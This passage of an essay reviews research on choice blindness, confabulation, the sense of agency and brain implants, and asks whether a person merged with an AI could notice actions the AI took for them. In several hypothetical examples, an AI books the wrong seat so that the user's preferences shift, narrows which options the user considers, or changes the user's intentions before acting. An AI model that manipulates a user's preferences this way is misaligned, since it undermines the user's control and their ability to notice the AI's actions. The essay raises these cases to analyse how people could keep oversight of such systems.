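### Jam, morals and votes

Few people have much at stake in a stranger's photograph, but choice blindness also occurs with more everyday choices. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket. Shoppers compared two jams or two teas, said which they preferred, then sampled their favourite again and explained the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a different variety under each lid, so the experimenters could swap the varieties by turning the jars over. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple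 and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed drink, they noticed no more than half. Trying to make shoppers care more about their choice did not help them notice, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg then studied moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with statements about general principles and issues in the news. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Their ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that an action was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it was not. The experimenters asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. 69% accepted at least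 one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

The following year the Lund group published a similar test from a Swedish general election campaign. They asked people how they meant to vote and what they thought about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Then they secretly altered enough answers to put each person in the opposite camp. Participants noticed 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the overall score that placed them on the other side. When the experimenters asked again about voting, 48% were open to either coalition, including people who had been undecided from the start. Opinion polls at the time put the share of swing voters at 10% at most.

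The election result shows that participants were open to a coalition a few minutes after a strange interview, not that they would vote for it. They also had good evidence against their own memory, because the paper in front of them seemed to show their own handwritten answers, which do not normally change. Someone who only half remembered an answer might sensibly trust the paper.

### Did people notice and keep quiet?

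James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that some participants might have noticed the switch and said nothing. Nobody had asked the participants to report anything odd, and telling an experimenter that he has handed over the wrong card is awkward. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the face experiment had confirmed that the effect was real and did not come from fear of speaking up, according to a report now on The Psychologist's website.

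The most direct challenge came two decades later from Grassi and colleagues in Tübingen. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) ran the test on a computer, without sleight of hand. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, then saw either their choice or the rejected picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and picked out those they thought had been swapped. Counting both kinds of detection, they caught 92%.

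Of the ten people who reported no swaps during the experiment, eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen, and nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who reported only some of the swaps had at first assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had malfunctioned. One person who never reported a swap visibly reacted to the first two but still gave reasons for the pictures.

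People who knowingly give reasons for a choice they did not make are playing along rather than confabulating, because they do not believe their answers. Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps that participants never mentioned as well as after those they reported.

The second experiment is weaker evidence against choice blindness. It used black-and-white faces, as in 2005, and 23 people reported 60% of the swaps at the time. But they later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported at the time nor identified later. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch without their becoming aware of it. An earlier pupil study by the Lund group and others favoured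 an explanation like the second, but pupil size alone cannot show which is right.

Hindsight may also have inflated the Tübingen figures. Everyone who answered the question after the trick was revealed said they had noticed it, and people may not like to admit that they were fooled. But hindsight cannot explain the results with colour photographs, because participants picked out the right pairs and few wrong ones. Computer versions of the test seem to greatly overstate how many people are unaware, though a good part of the effect seems to be real with unfamiliar faces. Nobody has checked the original card trick as thoroughly, and there the evidence for the wrong card is stronger and complaining is more awkward.

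How hard researchers should look for awareness depends partly on their purpose. In a strict test, they would stop people after every choice and ask whether the card was the right one. Johansson and colleagues accepted that this would have revealed more detections, but they wanted to know what people notice when nothing has put them on their guard. That question is more useful for a hybrid, whose user would not be quizzed after every action. But researchers would need a strict test to show that someone could not have known.

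### What helps people notice

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), found that people notice swaps more often when they have reason to doubt the experimenter. In their study, 77 students took a computer version of the face test, and for two groups the researchers staged a crash halfway through. An actor playing the experimenter came to fix it. He acted confident and capable with one group, and told the other he did not really know how to deal with such errors. At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the unsure experimenter reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of a group that had no crash.

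In a second experiment, the actor posed as another participant and either praised or criticized the laboratory in the waiting room. A quarter of those who heard criticism reported the first swap, while none of those who heard praise did. An online experiment with 442 people, which varied only the welcome message, found a smaller difference in the same direction. The effect faded within a few trials in each experiment. In the last two experiments, the doubtful participants also raised more false alarms, so they had probably become more willing to complain, whether or not they had become better at noticing swaps. Even so, most people who met the bungler missed the swap or didn't mention it.

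In a merger, a good AI would resemble the capable experimenter. The more often it had been right, the more readily its user would blame a mismatch on their own memory. That trust would be reasonable, but it would make the AI's rare wrong actions harder to catch.

How often people notice a swap depends heavily on the options, as the table shows. In *Haptic choice blindness*, Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton (2013) had people choose between objects by touch, and detection more than tripled when the objects were distinctive. In a study by Somerville and McGowan (cited by Grassi and colleagues), children who had chosen between familiar brands of chocolate caught most of the swaps.

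| What the experimenters swapped | Share of swaps people noticed |
|---|---|
| Photographs of unfamiliar faces, by card trick (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Jams and teas (Hall and colleagues) | At most a third, or half for the most different pairs |
| Objects chosen by touch (Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton) | About 22% for similar objects, 70% for distinctive ones |
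| Unfamiliar faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% at once, 72% in all |
| Colour photographs on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% at once, 92% in all |
| Familiar chocolate brands, chosen by children (Somerville and McGowan) | About 85% |

People also notice the swap more often when they were sure of their choice, and less often when days pass between the choice and the swap. Some studies found that people are better at catching changes to opinions they hold strongly. In one, people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misdeeds, such as cheating in an exam. But the evidence on personal importance is mixed. Another study cited by Marchant and colleagues found that personal relevance made no difference, and the chance of winning a voucher did not help in Tübingen. A prize may make people try harder without giving them a firmer preference to remember.

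In a Lund thesis, Vogel found that people still missed some swaps when they were told to look for them. Earlier, in 2005, the Lund group had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps at once if warned.

These findings narrow the idea, suggested by the split-brain cases, that people disown an action when it clashes with something they already intend. Participants in the face experiment had just chosen the other face, yet most accepted the one they were given. People seem to notice a clash only if their intention is firm and distinct enough to compare with what happened. Someone would probably notice if an AI resigned from their job for them, but they would be much less likely to notice if it chose the wrong one of two similar hotels or changed the tone of a message they had barely thought about. Most of what people might hand over to an AI is like the hotel or the message.

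### How a false answer becomes a real preference

In 2014 Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported that choice blindness could affect people's preferences after the interview ended. They had people choose between pairs of faces, sometimes presented the rejected face as the chosen one, and later showed the same pairs again. People who had accepted a swap tended to choose the face they had originally rejected. In a second experiment they also rated that face as more attractive than before.

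In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect on political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people answered questions about current issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Some only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to explain them. Later in the session, both groups' opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift remained a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had argued for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

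The most important detail is that arguing had an effect. If people had simply trusted the paper, giving reasons should not have mattered much. They seem to have partly persuaded themselves by arguing for the answer.

Psychologists already had evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies that avoided a flaw in the classic method and concluded that the effect is real. The swap studies show that preferences can also follow the choice people think they made. Conversely, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, led people to reach the outcome they wanted through what seemed to be the wrong movement. Participants confidently rejected the outcome, and their later preferences changed too.

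Grassi and colleagues caution that people who did not much mind which option they got may have changed their minds knowingly and then forgotten their first choice. They also point to studies by Taya and colleagues and by Rieznik and colleagues whose results fit less well with the after-effect. People who accept a swapped result do not always endorse it. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) tested choices of investments and pensions. Of the participants who had not noticed the swap, 62% gave explanations consistent with their original preference, and only 20% implied that their preference had changed much.

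Where the after-effect does occur, it complicates the distinction between steering and narrating. Suppose an AI books an aisle seat when its user would have chosen the window. The user assumes they made the choice and explains that they like to stretch their legs. The next time, they ask for an aisle seat and get one. They steered the second booking, because they would have got a window seat if they had asked for one. But they wanted the aisle because of a reason they had made up to explain the AI's choice.

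The AI in this example changes what the user wants without needing write access to the brain. It gives the user a false history of their own choices, and the user's preferences shift as they explain those choices. Even a system without this aim could have the same effect if its guesses were consistently wrong in one direction, and its designers might see the user's growing agreement as proof that it had learned the user's tastes.

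### Do people observe their reasons or infer them?

The idea behind these experiments was already in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead to their judgements and choices. When someone asks them why they did something, they work out a plausible cause from general beliefs about what makes people do such things. Their explanations are often right because those beliefs are often right, but an outsider with the same beliefs could have given the same explanations.

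In their best-known example, passers-by at a store examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. The further to the right a pair lay, the more people chose it, from 12% for the pair on the far left to 40% for the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

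The stocking experiment shows that people can be unaware of something that influenced them, but it is less clear whether it shows that they are wrong about how they decided. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection was only ever supposed to give access to the process. Suppose a shopper felt each pair from left to right, found the last at least as good as the others and settled on it. Position would have influenced the choice by setting the order, but the shopper could still truthfully say that they had compared the pairs and liked the feel of that one.

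The question was also a weak test of what people knew. Someone asked why they chose a pair of stockings will mention whatever seems relevant to stockings. They may have known that it was the last pair they touched but not thought it worth mentioning.

Johansson and Hall saw their work as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they and their colleagues pointed out that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no research programme was building on it. Nisbett and Wilson could usually show only that a group as a whole had misreported its reasons, whereas an experimenter who uses a swap can sometimes show that a particular person's statement is wrong.

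Two later studies suggest that people know more about their choices than the swaps imply. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students. Each student had three choices swapped, and for one of them the interviewer handed back the card face down. He then spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing, including what they saw first, where they looked next and how they knew they had decided. He avoided asking "why", which tends to prompt justifications. The student turned over the card only after this interview.

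Students detected 80% of the swaps after guided recall and 33% after the usual question. These figures include swaps they identified only when questioned at the end; they noticed 32% and 10% immediately, respectively. Guided recall improved detection even though the students had to remember the face for much longer.

The interviewer knew which cards had been swapped, and the sample was small. Half an hour of recalling a face may strengthen the memory as well as reveal it. But the result suggests that participants in the usual experiments had not lost the information about their choice. They described the picture in front of them when asked what they liked about it.

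Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied ordinary choices without tricking participants. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers correlated these stated weights with the actual weights, which they worked out from the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's stated weights rose and fell exactly in line with the actual ones, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

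General beliefs about homes and films cannot account for all of this accuracy. Morris and colleagues paid observers to work out each chooser's weights from that person's choices, and the observers did worse than the choosers had. The choosers evidently had some information about their own decisions that the observers lacked. They were worse at identifying the overall method they had used, such as relying on a single feature, than the weights. Between 35% and 47% got the method completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

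The conditions were favourable for accurate self-reports, because the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose and had listed the relevant features. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such list, and what influenced them would not have been on it. Both results can hold, since people can often tell how they weighed the things they considered but can miss whatever determined what they considered or in what order.

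An AI in a hybrid could easily be an influence of the second kind. If it chose which three suppliers came to the manager's mind, she might accurately describe how she compared them and not know there was a fourth. The same goes for a writer who picks from phrases an AI suggests.

### Confabulation after brain damage

Neurologists have long used the word confabulation for something more dramatic, a false account that a patient gives sincerely. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein describes a man whose doctor asks what he did at the weekend. The man gives a coherent, plausible account of attending a professional conference in New York, but he has been in hospital for months with a form of amnesia that can follow long-term heavy drinking.

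Some people whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke insist that it works, a condition called anosognosia. If a doctor asks them to raise the arm, they may say it is tired or that they have arthritis. Some say they have just raised it.

Hirstein proposes that confabulation requires two faults. First, damage to memory or to the perception of the body produces a false impression, or leaves a gap that the patient fills. Then the process that would normally check the claim and hold it back also fails. He links this checking mainly to the frontal lobes. The theory explains why many people with amnesia say they can't remember, and why most people with a paralysed arm know it is paralysed. They have the first fault without the second.

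In Hirstein's view, people confabulate when they confidently believe a claim on poor grounds and don't realise, though they should, that the grounds are poor. A confabulation could therefore be true by luck. His account also covers split-brain patients, whose interpreter lacks the facts, and healthy people who give reasons for choices they did not make.

Anosognosia may be partly a defence against terrible news, as some clinicians have thought, but two findings suggest that this is not the full explanation. People whose right arm is paralysed seem to deny it less often than people whose left arm is paralysed, though their news is just as bad. (The comparison is imperfect, because the strokes that paralyse the right arm often damage speech too.) Doctors have also found that cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the balance organs, can make some patients briefly admit that the arm is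 paralysed, and it is not obvious why this would weaken an emotional defence.

A more serious difficulty for Hirstein is that the second fault, the failure of checking, is hard to observe separately from confabulation. Some patients confabulate without doing badly on tests of frontal-lobe function. If confabulation is the main sign that checking has failed, the failure does not explain much.

The two-part account is still useful for comparing patients with healthy people. In the face experiment, the experimenter supplied the false information, and the participants were able to check it but nothing prompted them to. A clumsy experimenter or an unhurried interviewer was enough to make them do better. Someone with anosognosia, by contrast, can watch their arm lie still and keep saying it moved. A healthy person in a hybrid would presumably be more like the participants, and so open to correction.

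However, guided recall worked for the students because each had made a choice and could remember something about it. If an AI started an action by itself, the user would have no earlier choice to recall. A careful user might notice that they had no memory of deciding, just as the split-brain patient realised that he had no idea how he had picked the spoon. But people do many things every day without remembering a decision, so the user could not infer from the missing memory that the action was the AI's.

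## How the brain judges whether an action was its own

Someone who reaches for a light switch and sees the light come on has a sense of agency, the feeling or judgement that they caused it. They seldom have to search their memory to find out whether they did. A human merged with AI would presumably rely on the same feeling to tell their own actions from the AI's. How well that would work depends on what produces the feeling, which psychologists disagree about.

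### Comparing a movement with a prediction

The comparator model began as an explanation of how the brain controls movement. When a person wants to turn on a light, the motor system sends the muscles a command meant to bring the hand to the switch. It also uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see and feel, then compares the prediction with the actual sensory input. The review *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system relying on the senses alone would be slow to correct its errors. According to the model, the comparison also produces the sense of agency. The person feels "I did it" if the difference is small, but if it is large, the movement or its result seems to have some other cause.

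A simple way to write the comparison is:

*E* = |*s* − *ŝ*| / *σ*

Here *s* is the actual sensation, *ŝ* is the predicted one, and *σ* is how much the two usually differ for that kind of action. The basic model uses only the difference between *s* and *ŝ*. Dividing by *σ* adjusts for people being used to more error in some actions than in others.

Suppose someone presses a key and expects a click 50 milliseconds later, and the delay usually varies by about 20 milliseconds. If the click comes after 60 milliseconds, *E* is 10/20, or 0.5. If it comes after 250 milliseconds, *E* is 200/20, or 10. With a threshold of 2, the person would feel that they had caused the first click but not the second. These numbers are invented, but *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, another review, reports that people in experiments feel less agency when researchers delay or distort the results of their movements.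 The model may also explain why it is hard to tickle oneself, since an accurate prediction could cancel part of the sensation.

*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that prediction matters. In two experiments, each with 16 people, participants tried to hit a target on a screen by moving a pen across a tablet. They could not see their arm or the cursor. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes showed the wrong colour. Under the comparator model, someone who missed but saw green should have felt little control, because their brain would have predicted a miss from the motor command.

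Instead, people felt in control when they saw green, even when they had missed a target 60 pixels wide by up to 120 pixels. The accuracy of their movement made little or no difference. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that people compare the result with their goal. In the formula, the goal would replace the predicted sensation. The experiments cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that people like to take credit for success. The participants may also have had little idea where their hidden hand had gone.

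People sometimes take credit for successes that are not theirs. In earlier work that Schreiner and colleagues cite, people accepted responsibility for typing errors that someone had secretly inserted, and claimed corrections they had not made. In other experiments, people steered a dot towards a target while a computer blocked any key press that would have sent it the wrong way. Although the blocking reduced their influence over the dot, they felt more in control of it. A BCI that quietly corrected its user's mistakes might well have the same effect.

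### Wegner's rival account

The comparator model applies most easily to moving one's own body. It is less clear what the model would predict when an AI sends an email, because the user has issued no motor command on which to base a prediction. In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's account, which does not require a motor command, people infer that they caused an action much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another.

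Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, ask readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move, just before it does. If the same thing happened again a little later, they would probably start to feel that they were moving the branch. The two psychologists argue that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs.

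On this account, the feeling depends on three conditions. The thought must come just before the action (priority), fit the action (consistency) and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity). The viewer would not feel responsible if the branch moved before they thought of it moving, if a nearby chicken fell over instead, or if they noticed a lumberjack shaking the tree.

Wegner and Wheatley tested how much timing matters in their I Spy experiment. Each of 51 students sat opposite someone who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. The two rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys from the book I Spy. About every 30 seconds, music played as a cue to stop. The student then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

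The students also heard words through headphones, such as "swan". On four trials, the accomplice had been told to stop the cursor on the object named in the student's headphones. The word came 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. The students rated these forced stops at 52 on average, with higher ratings when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than at the other two times. When the accomplice let them stop where they liked, the average was 56.

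The article says the experiment led people to believe that they had intentionally caused an action they were forced to perform. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias disagrees in *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005), pointing out that the timing of the word raised the ratings only from about 45 to about 60. Students remained unsure, and a rating near the middle seems fair when two people have their hands on the same mouse. Students rated even their free stops at only 56, which also suggests that the scale was a poor measure. The data were thin too, because the accomplice could not always force the stop. Only 27 to 40 students gave usable answers at each timing, and only eight did so at all four.

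Nahmias also doubts that the three conditions are enough to produce a normal sense of agency. He cites the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Christina, who had lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and the movements had no other apparent cause, yet she felt disembodied. The conditions don't all seem necessary either. Skilled musicians feel that they are playing even when they aren't consciously thinking about the next note.

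The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a well-timed thought can make people somewhat more inclined to say they intended an action. In *The mind's best trick* (2003), Wegner denied that his theory means conscious thought never causes action. He called the feeling of will a "rough-and-ready guide" to what causes our actions.

People can also fail to recognize their own actions. In experiments by Wegner and Fuller that Wegner and Wheatley describe, students tried to sense the muscle movements of a partner whose fingers lay on theirs, and pressed "yes" or "no" keys on the partner's behalf. They answered 87% of some easy questions correctly. The partner had not heard the questions, so the students had produced the answers themselves, yet they gave the partner 37% of the credit. They disowned part of their work because they could see another person who might have done it.

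If Wegner was right about exclusivity, a user who sees the AI as something separate may credit it with their own decisions. Musk wants an AI that its user would experience as part of themselves. Such an AI would no longer seem to be a competing cause, so its user would have one less reason to doubt that they had acted.

### What brain stimulation does to the feeling

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the brain with a weak electric current. If a movement follows, they know what caused it and can ask the patient about it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced movements by stimulating the motor cortex. According to Wegner, some looked complex and voluntary, but patients typically said that they had not made them and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them.

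Penfield's patients had not intended to move, and they were right not to feel that they had. Wegner took this as evidence that the feeling of will is an addition to voluntary action, not a cause of it. On its own, though, the result suggests that the sense of agency can be quite accurate.

The physiologist José Delgado described a very different case in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). He stimulated fibres deep in a patient's brain, and the patient slowly turned their head and body as if looking for something. The same thing happened six times over two days. Each time, the patient regarded the movement as their own and gave a reason, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise".

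These answers resemble those of the split-brain patients, but Delgado saw another possibility. The current might have made the patient hallucinate, and the patient might then have looked around in response. In that case "I heard a noise" was an honest and roughly correct explanation of the movement, though the patient was mistaken about where the noise came from.

Desmurget and colleagues separated intention from movement more clearly in *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans* (2009), a study of seven patients whose brains they stimulated during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak, but did not move. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex,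 further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

So a current can make someone want to move without moving, believe they have moved when they haven't, or move without knowing it. The patients who believed they had moved may have been aware of a predicted movement that never happened, which would fit the comparator model. But there were only seven patients, all with brain tumours.

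Where a device stimulates the brain can affect whether the user feels that the resulting action is their own. The review *From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports that stimulating the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, can produce an urge to move, or movements that patients regard as their own. Movements produced by stimulating the primary motor cortex may seem imposed from outside. A device that acted on earlier stages of a decision might therefore seem less foreign than one that moved the user's hand, though the evidence comes from a small number of surgical patients.

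A magnetic pulse from outside the skull can have a similar effect. In a 1992 study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, people heard a click and chose whether to move their left or right index finger. Pulses over the motor cortex biased the choice when people responded quickly, yet the participants still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley call the result suggestive, because the study gives little detail about how the researchers measured that feeling.

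### A paralysed man judges his own hand

The most direct evidence about BCIs comes from *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022), a study of one man in his twenties whose hands were paralysed by a spinal injury. He had 96 electrodes in the area of his motor cortex that controls the right hand, and two years' practice with the system. A decoder identified which movement he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles to produce it.

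On each trial, the experimenters told him to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. Once the decoder had recognised the attempt, he received feedback that either matched the movement or was its opposite, such as his hand closing when he tried to open it. In the first experiment, he saw a virtual arm in place of his own. In the second, the sleeve moved his real hand, which he could not see, though he could feel which movement it was making. The third combined both kinds of feedback. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement and rated his confidence from 0 to 100.

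| What he saw | What he felt | Said he generated the movement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching movement | Uninformative stimulation | 93.8% | 71 |
| Opposite movement | Uninformative stimulation | 5.2% | 73 |
| A still hand | Matching movement | 97.5% | 74 |
| A still hand | Opposite movement | 8.8% | 65 |
| Matching movement | Matching movement | 100% | 84 |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 7.6% | 72 |
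| Opposite movement | Matching movement | 68.9% | 59 |
| Matching movement | Opposite movement | 52.2% | 55 |

When what he saw and felt agreed, he was very good at telling a matching movement from a reversed one. When they disagreed, he relied somewhat more on what he felt and was less sure of his answers. The comparator model and Schreiner's account both predict this. The movement he was attempting was also his goal, so the experiment cannot show whether he compared the result with the attempted movement or with the goal.

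The feedback also changed his brain activity. Before his hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Afterwards, it more strongly reflected the movement the sleeve had produced than the one he had intended. When he felt the opposite movement, the decoder's score for his intended movement fell and its score for the opposite one rose. A decoder that treated this later activity as a new intention would partly be reading the effects of its own output.

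Serino and colleagues warn against generalising from one man. He was an unusually skilled user and might have learned to recognise how the skin of his forearm felt during each pattern of stimulation. His injury may also have changed how his brain handles movement and touch.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, went back to his data to find out why he claimed some of the mixed-feedback movements but not others. About a quarter of a second before his hand moved, a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex tended to be at one point in its cycle for the movements he later claimed, and at roughly the opposite point for those he disowned. The strength of the rhythm made no difference. His answer therefore depended partly on the state of his brain before he had any feedback to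 judge. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet altered the rhythm to see whether the answers change.

The same researchers then ran an experiment that resembles the case of the pedestrian pressing a button at a timed crossing. Thirty healthy people wore electrode caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp. They learned to close a virtual hand by imagining squeezing their own, and the researchers checked that each person could do it. In the main part of the experiment, two-thirds of the trials were fake. The participant began imagining on cue, and the hand closed three to five and a half seconds later regardless of their brain activity.

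After each movement, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt they had generated it. They gave the fake trials 5.75 on average and the real ones 5.57, a difference well within chance. When the researchers told them the truth at the end, they all said they had not noticed.

Participants did not steer the fake trials by the steering test, because the hand would have closed even if they had relaxed. Yet they felt about as much control as when the interface worked, though not a great deal in either case. The averages are hard to interpret because the researchers had asked people to treat 5 as the midpoint. The comparison is also imperfect because participants chose when to start the real trials but not the fake ones.

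The formula helps explain why nobody noticed. In the implanted man's experiments, his decoder took 1.2 seconds on average to recognise a movement, varying by about 0.48 seconds. If it took 0.2 seconds longer than average, *E* would be only about 0.4, compared with 10 for the same delay in the key-press example. The scalp system was slower still. Its users had learned to expect an irregular delay, so a random delay of similar length was unlikely to seem wrong. The virtual hand also did what they were imagining, and they saw nothing else that might have moved it. A faster and more regular interface would make this kind of fake easier to detect.

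### Actions with no definite expectation

The implanted man and the volunteers with the virtual hand always had a specific movement in mind. The man almost always said the movement wasn't his when all the feedback about it was reversed, but he often said it was his when only what he saw or only what he felt was reversed. An AI connected to someone's brain would often act on a much vaguer instruction, or none.

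Suppose the manager from the opening example wants to deal with the supplier's offer but has not decided how. The AI could refuse it, ask for better terms or wait a week, and her expectation is too vague for any of these to contradict it. The AI could also change what she wants first, so that she comes to favour refusing and then sees a refusal that matches her intention. In either case, there may be no mismatch for her to notice, however good she is at noticing them. This is an inference from experiments on simple movements and choices, and nobody has tested it in a person with an AI connected to their brain.

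The first half of the inference fits the choice-blindness studies, in which people were more likely to accept a swap when they had no firm preference. But a recent study of people instructing a computer suggests that it needs a limit. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people play a simple online game and analysed results from 47 of them. The aim was to collect points by moving a ghost left or right. In one condition, players pressed an arrow key, and the computer spoke the direction they had chosen and moved the ghost. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random.

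Players mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had chosen it, even if its choice won them points. So people do not automatically claim to have caused whatever a computer does after they start it, even when they like the result.

But the game made the computer's part easy to see. Players knew that pressing the space bar didn't choose a direction, and they heard a synthetic voice announce one, so the computer was what Wegner would call an obvious competing cause. They also had no reason to think that the computer was acting on their wishes, since it lost them points about as often as it won them. A good AI would usually choose something its user liked, and a merged one might not announce its choices. The study shows that people can recognise when they have left a choice open, but it doesn't show whether they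 would still do so if the AI's choice reached them as a thought.

Didion and colleagues also measured agency indirectly, using intentional binding, which is people's tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Players showed binding between their key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, even when they had chosen the direction. They judged that they had caused the movement, but by this measure they did not feel that they had. Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency. If it does, people who instruct an AI may already rely more on judgement than on feeling to decide what they have done.

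In an experiment by Coyle and others that Didion and colleagues describe, people kept their sense of agency when a computer helped them a little but felt less of it when the computer helped a lot, even though the help brought them closer to their goals. People may notice when a machine takes over a task they are trying to do themselves, but it is less clear that they would notice if it took over a choice they had not begun to make.

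The second half of the inference, about changed intentions, has some experimental support. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews experiments in which people pressed a left or right key to match an arrow. Just before the arrow appeared, the researchers flashed another one too briefly for people to notice. When both arrows pointed the same way, people selected the correct key more easily and felt more control over what the key press produced, even though the hidden arrow had not made the result more predictable. A device that nudged its user towards one option might likewise make the resulting action feel more like their own.

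### What people with implants report

Interviews with people who have lived with brain implants give some idea of how these effects might feel over months or years. There are few such interviews, and the devices are much simpler than any the merger proposals describe.

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The device only gave advice, so the person still had to decide whether to take medication or stay at home. Some felt more confident and more in control of their lives, and one woman felt the device had become part of her. Others found it distressing, because the warnings constantly reminded them that they were ill and made them feel less in control.

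The device had the same job in each case, so its function cannot fully explain why some people felt in control and others didn't. The accuracy of the warnings and what each person could do about them may also have mattered. Users could see a warning, knew that it came from the implant, and could ignore it.

Devices that stimulate the brain do not give their users that separation. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), Yuste, Goering and colleagues describe a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years. He had begun to wonder about how he behaved with other people, and could not tell whether a remark that later seemed inappropriate came from the device, his depression or something deeper in himself. He said the boundary had blurred until he was not sure who he was.

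Unlike Penfield's patients, he did not report that the device had pulled the words out of him. He seems to have doubted the words because he thought about them afterwards and knew he had an implant. Someone who had forgotten about the implant, or trusted it completely, might not have doubted them.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes another case, a man with a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder in a brain area involved in reward. Some months after treatment began, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened to almost nothing else. Clinicians could see the stimulation's effect because he went back to the bands he had liked before whenever the stimulator ran down or was accidentally off.

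He steered his choice of music in the ordinary sense, since he put on what he wanted to hear, but what he wanted depended on the stimulator. Each record he played matched his intention, so comparing his actions with his intentions could not have revealed the stimulator's influence. That influence showed in his choosing something else when the stimulator was off.

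## Whether a person could stop an AI-driven action in time

Even if people merged with AI could not feel which actions were their own, they might still keep control by stopping the ones they objected to. They would only have to notice an action before it happened and prevent it. That takes time, and brain researchers have spent decades measuring how much time people have to cancel even their own movements.

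### Libet's clock

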